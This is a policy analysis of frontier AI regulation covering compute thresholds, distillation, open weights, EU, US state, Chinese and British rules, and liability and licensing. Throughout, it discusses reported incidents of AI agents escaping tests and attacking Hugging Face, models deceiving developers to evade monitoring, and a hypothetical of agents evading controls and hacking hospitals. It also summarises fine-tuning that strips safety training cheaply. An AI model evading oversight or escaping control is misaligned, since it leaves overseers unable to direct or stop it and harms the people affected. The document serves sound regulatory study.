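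6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or about 10²⁶. Someone who knows the hardware can reach the same figure by another route. If 30,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Many developers publish neither set of figures. For their models, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold. A regulator can ask the developer instead, but Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all had no independent technical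 way to check the answer.

### How many models each line catches

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the model the 2023 pause letter used as its benchmark, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. American legislators have mostly chosen a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July.

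Epoch AI's list of models above the European threshold, which ends in mid-2025, includes 33 models from 12 developers, among them the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Several, including OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate.

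Both totals must be higher now, but the more recent figures are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in the low scenario, 80 in the high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator's workload will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, because one company can train a dozen of them and has to fulfill many of its duties, such as writing a safety plan, only once.

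### How a fixed line ages

The counts rise because training runs keep getting larger. Epoch's median scenario has the compute of the largest run growing 4.6 times a year, so a fixed line soon catches models well behind the frontier. Meanwhile, better training methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so increasingly capable models fit under the line. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the time until 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what once took 10²⁶ is

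*t* = log 10 / log *g*.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10²⁵ does the work of 10²⁶ | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Nobody knows which row is right. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Some later estimates from benchmark scores are around six times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the measured gain came from a few inventions that help mainly at large scale, and that small models improved far more slowly. If so, models below the compute threshold would take longer to gain dangerous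 abilities than these estimates imply.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown that a model well below both thresholds can compete. It reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 further. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes the claim that R1 rivalled leading proprietary systems at a fraction of the cost.

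Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. If it is meant to catch the most capable models because they may have abilities nobody has seen before, it should rise with the frontier, and the regulator can stop watching older models that have proved harmless. But if the danger is that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because that help is just as dangerous when next year's model provides it with a tenth of the compute. A lower threshold would cover many more models. In May 2025 Epoch AI already counted at least 324 that were probably above 10²³ FLOP.

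Political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it and adding a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to move it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the European Commission had still not committed to a change.

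### What a training total leaves out

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a larger "teacher" model. Suppose the student has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 5 trillion tokens of this text. Training it takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating each token takes about two operations per active teacher parameter, so a teacher with 500 billion active parameters adds 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if the law counts both, the total of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below either threshold, although the student may have acquired much of what the teacher learned in a far larger training run. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model does not mention the teacher's compute.

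Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, or by running many copies together. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of "reasoning" models such as o1 from their scores, because part of their performance comes from computation at the time of use. Training compute totals also do not reflect how many agents attacked Hugging Face or how persistent they were.

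The FRONTIER Act deals better with later training by the developer itself. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and doing the rest of the training later. The wording is less clear about training by others. If a start-up downloads a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it for a week, a lawyer could argue either that the start-up has trained a frontier model or that only the week of fine-tuning counts.

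Some dangerous changes to a model take almost no compute. Gomes describes experiments in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of an open model, Llama-2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they needed as few as ten examples and less than $0.20. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly two billionths of the European threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification is significant, with a third of the original training compute as a rough guide, so this kind of tampering would not make someone a provider.

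A law may also miss a large model because nobody outside the company uses it. Springlex's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces wording that excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model. The FRONTIER Act would cover developers as soon as they start training a frontier model, which suits the danger of losing control much better.

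### Open weights

A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard or cut off a customer. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the weights, fine-tune the refusals away and run the result on their own machine. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools now let people run compressed versions on consumer hardware. If a published model later turns out to help with biological weapons, a regulator can fine the developer but cannot recall every copy.

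Restricting the publication of model weights has drawbacks. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, points out that most countries cannot train a frontier model. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only one a hospital or ministry can adapt without sending its data abroad. Independent researchers also learn much from weights they can inspect, and publication keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

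Gomes also argues that restrictions drive use into places where nobody is watching, but his evidence for this is thinner. He cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but they don't measure what happens when a developer keeps its weights private. His fine-tuning argument is also weaker than he suggests, because although closed models are vulnerable too, their developers can inspect the training examples and close an account. He proposes building safeguards into chips instead. For one such safeguard, on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years to become widespread enough.

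A legislator who does not want to ban open weights can make their release a separate trigger for oversight. The FRONTIER Act lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The timing is sensible because the developer can still decide not to release the weights. But the provision covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many downloadable models, including DeepSeek's R1, used far less.

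### Measured capability

A capability threshold applies directly to what the legislator cares about. If the test is whether a model can give substantial help in making a pathogen, it makes no difference whether the model is large, distilled or open. The test can also cover specialised models, which a compute threshold can miss. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. The FRONTIER Act would exclude most biology models anyway, because it applies only to models designed for general use. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, addressed this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

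A regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so a capability trigger comes too late for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft or monitoring agents in internal tests. Developers can test partly trained versions, but an ability may emerge between two tests or only after someone connects the model to better tools. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI saw when it reran its cyber tests with ChatGPT's usual software was a change in behaviour rather than ability, but it shows how much the tester's choice of set-up can affect whether a model crosses a threshold.

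Using a test to decide which models the law covers is also circular, because the law has to say who must run the test before anyone knows the result. Testing every small model for every danger would be absurd. The EU uses compute to get around this. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is formally in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission can therefore designate a small but dangerous model if somebody notices it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, from an internal note, that the Commission put off work on the systemic-risk criteria this year, so the EU will probably keep classifying models mainly by compute.

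### The size of the company

A company's revenue and spending are easier to check than its models' capabilities, and a size threshold spares companies that could not afford to comply. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends it as a way to regulate a handful of companies without burdening start-ups.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two size tiers above the bill's basic one. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Affiliates count toward these thresholds, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. The spending test improves on revenue alone, which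 would classify Aramco as a very large AI developer because of its oil revenue.

But a developer must meet both tests. A laboratory that raises $10 billion from investors, spends it all on training and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report serious incidents but would not need a published safety plan or an annual audit. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, originally planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. Removing the revenue test would close this gap at little cost, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

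Small companies with cheap, capable models are harder to cover, because a spending threshold low enough to include them would also include hundreds of harmless businesses. Criminals who strip the safeguards from a downloaded model will not register with an agency at any threshold, so the main drawback of a higher threshold is that it leaves out careless but law-abiding small developers whom a regulator could have warned.

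### The type of activity

Some activities are risky no matter who carries them out or whether they lead to a product. The FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

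This trigger would apply when a developer starts handing its research to AI systems, which may be when its staff begin to lose track of what those systems are doing. But drafters will struggle to define it. Programmers everywhere use AI to write code, and a law that covered all of them would be useless. A company could get around a definition based on "little human involvement" by having an engineer click "approve" on every experiment. A better test might be whether the system chooses and runs experiments on frontier models for days without a person reviewing the results, although an inspector would need internal records to check even that. Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was still not public.

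### Combining triggers and changing them later

A law's coverage depends heavily on whether a developer must meet all of its triggers or only one. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that have a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and also meet the revenue and spending thresholds. Utah's HB 286 had a similar design, with a 10²⁶ threshold and the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. Despite this narrow trigger, the bill died in the state senate after the Trump administration objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In the EU, one trigger is enough, since a model can enter the systemic-risk class through its compute or by designation.

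Four invented cases show the difference.

| Case | EU systemic-risk rules | FRONTIER Act, "large" tier |
|---|---|---|
| Model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, sold by a company with $10 billion in revenue and as much AI spending | Yes | Yes |
| The same model at a laboratory that sells nothing | Doubtful before it reaches the market | No, lowest tier only |
| Distilled model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with published weights | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
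| Specialised biology model of 10²⁴ FLOP | No, unless it counts as general-purpose | No |

Both systems let officials change the thresholds without new legislation. The Commission can raise or lower the European threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that it drafts and that the European Parliament and member states can block. The law prescribes no formula for the change. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new official in the Commerce Department would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

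A one-way power assures companies that an ambitious regulator cannot gradually extend its reach to the whole software industry, and anyone who worries about state power should value that. But it leaves only Congress to respond if a dangerous ability comes to require little compute. Changes would also take effect at least 180 days after publication, so two and a half years could pass between one review and the next change. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 16-fold if efficiency triples each year, and nearly 90-fold if it improves sixfold each year.

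A power to designate individual models would fill this gap with less disruption than lowering the compute threshold for everyone. The official could apply the rules to a distilled model that had done badly in a test for biological weapons, give reasons and face an appeal, while hundreds of harmless models of the same size stayed exempt. Compute would then work best as a simple first filter for duties such as registration and testing, with heavier duties depending on the test results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, relies far more on compute. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require every developer above a compute threshold to submit its models for government testing before selling them. Miscounting compute by a factor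 of two matters little if the company only has to register, but under that bill it could delay a product.

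## What national laws already require

By December 2026, binding rules for frontier models were in force in the European Union and California. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Britain has no frontier AI law, and neither does the United States at the federal level, where the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. China has regulated AI services for years, mostly for reasons other than existential risk.

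### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model and places it on the European market. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the compute threshold or will meet it, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. Models with systemic risk carry four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces. The provider must:

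1. evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

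The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as any risk specific to the most capable models that could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers both human extinction and a flood of fake news before an election. The four duties do not mention loss of control. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves, but recitals create no duties.

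### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in its safety and security chapter how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the chapter. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

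A signatory first writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office. It then looks for systemic risks in each model. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code describes as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the company defines levels of danger and states in advance which levels it would accept. It tests the model, adds safeguards and tests again. If a risk is still unacceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

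The findings go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office must receive before the model reaches the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this rule because developers have so far mostly judged their own work. The company must also specify which attackers its security measures are meant to stop, including any among its own staff.

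For existential risk, the rule against going ahead is the most important part of the Code, because it covers development as well as release. The rule is weak because the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object that a lenient limit breaches the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit. A signatory can also weaken its framework later, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026. It would then have to send the AI Office the new version within five business days and explain the change.

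### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

Providers have had to comply with these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the official text published by the European Commission, Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information by a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company put safeguards in place, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

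The Commission's fourth power, under Article 101, is to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the company withholds a document or refuses a request to withdraw its model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

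None of this amounts to licensing, because a company that has signed the Code must send in its report before release but does not have to wait for approval. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave her opinion that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

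So far the Commission has publicly used only the first power. In late August the AI Office sent two sets of requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

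On 6 November the AI Office put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

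Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction*, and any case would have to settle that question. The companies can point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models in research before they reach the market, but the Commission can cite the second duty above, which covers risks from development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

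The European Commission's earlier guidance may also help its case. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The guidance makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service for one's own use refers to use in the Union, so a test on American servers may not qualify. The Commission's case looks stronger for models that were already on sale in Europe when they escaped than for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

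The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and others also wrote to EU leaders in November to complain that the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

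### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing its predecessor, SB 1047. The new law relies on public disclosure and does not require a way to shut models down or extensive testing before release, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents this as a way to gather evidence for later regulation of the technology without halting its development.

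New York and Illinois took the same approach. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to publish | Safety framework, updated yearly, and a report on each new model | Safety framework and transparency reports | The same, plus audit results |
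| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

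New York's law was considerably weakened before it was finalized. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version also omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It does create an oversight office, funded by large developers, within the state's Department of Financial Services.

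Illinois then brought audits back, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance, including whether the company follows its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues call them part of a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as effectively a national standard. The second description seems more accurate, because a company that reports within 72 hours, handles emergencies within 24 and pays for the Illinois audit will have met most of what all three require. Congress could still preempt them by passing a federal law that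 overrides state laws.

The definitions in SB 53 determine how much the state will learn. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the legislature giving loss of control as one of its reasons for acting.

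However, the developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", and loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the outside investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have argued that the company owed California no report.

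SB 53 better addresses risks inside the company. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who warn of serious dangers. Its fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't.

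### China

China comes closer to licensing AI than any Western government, although its rules address a danger other than existential risk. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a chatbot needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval before the public can use it.

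A government standards committee described the assessment in a 2024 technical document. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the ones it should not answer. Most of the risks on the committee's list concern political content, discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. Since September 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and metadata.

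The Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test.

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously in their written guidance. The 2024 document advised providers to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. The second version of the same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, goes further. It makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and considers systems that might compete with humans for power. But the framework is only guidance, with no fines for ignoring it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but doesn't set a test that a frontier model must pass.

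### The United Kingdom

The UK government was early to ask AI developers for safety plans, encouraging them to publish their policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* already listed loss of control among the risks. Publication is still voluntary, as is the government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but no such law exists. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel them to take part.

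General laws fill only part of the gap. If an AI agent stole patient records from a British hospital, data protection law would normally require the hospital to tell the regulator within 72 hours. That duty falls on the hospital, which may not know that an AI system was responsible.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It sells the model in Europe and in all three American states, and it has signed the Code of Practice. At noon on Monday 6 March 2028, when every duty in the state laws applies, its staff discover that agents running on the model have evaded the company's controls. The agents have broken into hospital networks in Lyon and Chicago, causing a patient's death, and are still active.

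| Authority | What the developer owes | Deadline | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Warning to a suitable authority, such as the police, because lives are in danger | Noon on 7 March | $1 million |
| California | Incident report to the Office of Emergency Services | 21 March | $1 million |
| New York | Incident report | Noon on 9 March | $1 million |
| Illinois | Incident report | Noon on 9 March | A civil penalty |
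| EU | First report to the AI Office | 8 March if the disruption to the hospitals is irreversible, otherwise 11 March | $60 million |

The European deadlines come from the Code, which gives companies two days to report irreversible damage to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). British AI rules would require nothing, and China's would also require nothing if the company offered no service there. If the same incident had happened in December 2026, only the Californian and European deadlines would have applied.

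The maximum European fine is 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. The alternative limit of €15 million is higher only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For this developer, $60 million is about 11 days of revenue, and $1 million is less than four and a half hours of revenue.

The incident alone does not trigger any of these fines. A company that had assessed the risk properly, kept to its framework and reported on time might pay nothing under these laws, although the patient's family could still sue. If the company concealed the attack, the Commission could fine it for failing to report and for supplying misleading information.

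### What the laws do about existential risk

These laws are best at revealing risks to regulators, who now receive safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports that developers once shared only voluntarily. Much of this information remains confidential. The AI Office must protect trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and publishes anonymised summaries instead. Outsiders will therefore depend on regulators to notice patterns.

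Reporting deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident, a flaw that matters especially for loss of control. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May 2026 but did not link their agents to the break-in until 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have started in July. A company that monitors its agents badly will discover and report less, and will get more lenient treatment under the law than a careful rival unless somebody also checks its monitoring. The Code requires monitoring in principle, and the Illinois auditors could examine it from 2028 if the developer commits to it in its framework.

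California's definition also leaves out near misses. Airlines have to report many dangerous events in which nobody is hurt, and regulators learn from them before a crash. Such reports matter even more for a risk that nobody could learn from afterwards. Adding loss of control without injury to the list of critical safety incidents would create little extra work for developers, and the July attack would then clearly have qualified.

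Only the European and Chinese rules let an AI regulator keep a dangerous model off the market. China can refuse approval before launch but tests mainly for content. The EU can act against any systemic risk, but the measures listed in Article 93 are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which removes it from customers and leaves the weights with the developer. The EU could also request safeguards for the developer's own tests, if the courts accept that the Act applies there. Neither system mentions a power to halt a training run. The fine may also be too small to enforce a recall by itself. If the model in the example earned $20 million a month in Europe, the developer could cover the largest single fine by ignoring a recall for three months, though the Commission could open a second case.

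The American laws mostly require a company to follow its own plan. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, which makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. A developer may lower its standards if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's law, SB 53, was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in it prevented the change. The Illinois audits will test whether developers do what they promised, but auditors will have no breach to report if a company follows a weak plan.

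The three states' laws still improve on the White House Accord, because a large developer can now face financial penalties for a false statement about compliance or catastrophic risk, and employees who expose one have legal protection. The states' attorneys general can sue a developer for filing inadequate documents, failing to make required reports or breaking its own commitments. None of the three acts lets an official order a developer to switch off a model.

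## Powers to approve, block or shut down a model

Congress has never passed a law designed to let officials stop a dangerous frontier model, but several pending bills would give them that power. The mildest power under discussion is a duty of care, which courts enforce after something has gone wrong. Licences, emergency orders, compulsory shutdowns and bans are progressively stronger. The burden of proof also matters greatly, because it determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. A model that needs a licence stays off the market until its developer shows that it is safe enough, whereas a model subject only to emergency orders keeps running until an official shows that it is dangerous.

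### Liability and a duty of care

Under ordinary negligence law, a company must take reasonable care not to injure people it could foreseeably harm. Nobody approves its products in advance. A victim who sues must convince a court that the company was probably careless and that its carelessness probably caused the injury, and the losing side can appeal.

These cases are hard to win against an AI developer. The victim of a cyberattack may not know which model carried it out, and courts have not settled how much care a developer owes to strangers. A statute could define that duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators want developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes two narrower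 bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. The FRONTIER Act would give victims no new claim against developers. It would also shield the organisations that the government licenses to assess the largest developers, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

Liability works badly for existential risk because no court would be left to award damages, and even a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer long before it had paid. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Let *q* be the chance that some careless conduct causes a catastrophe of size *L*, and *c* the chance that it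 causes a smaller accident instead. The developer pays for the whole risk on average if the punitive damages after each smaller accident are

*D* = *q* × *L* / *c*.

If a $100 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening and a smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance, the award *D* is $100 billion. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, the award would be 2,000 times the harm. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so an award this large would probably not survive an appeal. The jury would also have to estimate *q*, on which experts differ enormously.

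### Licensing before training or release

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, examined the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards against misuse often fail after release, and copies spread easily. They wanted registration of developers, and official safety standards with a way to enforce them. The strongest enforcement option they considered was licensing, which would require a developer to get permission to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

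Drug approval is one precedent. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe for its intended use and provide substantial evidence that it works. The agency usually aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, and the company can challenge a refusal in court.

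Aircraft certification is more exact. A manufacturer must show that its design meets published standards, and a failure that would destroy a large airliner must be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration must then certify each aircraft individually.

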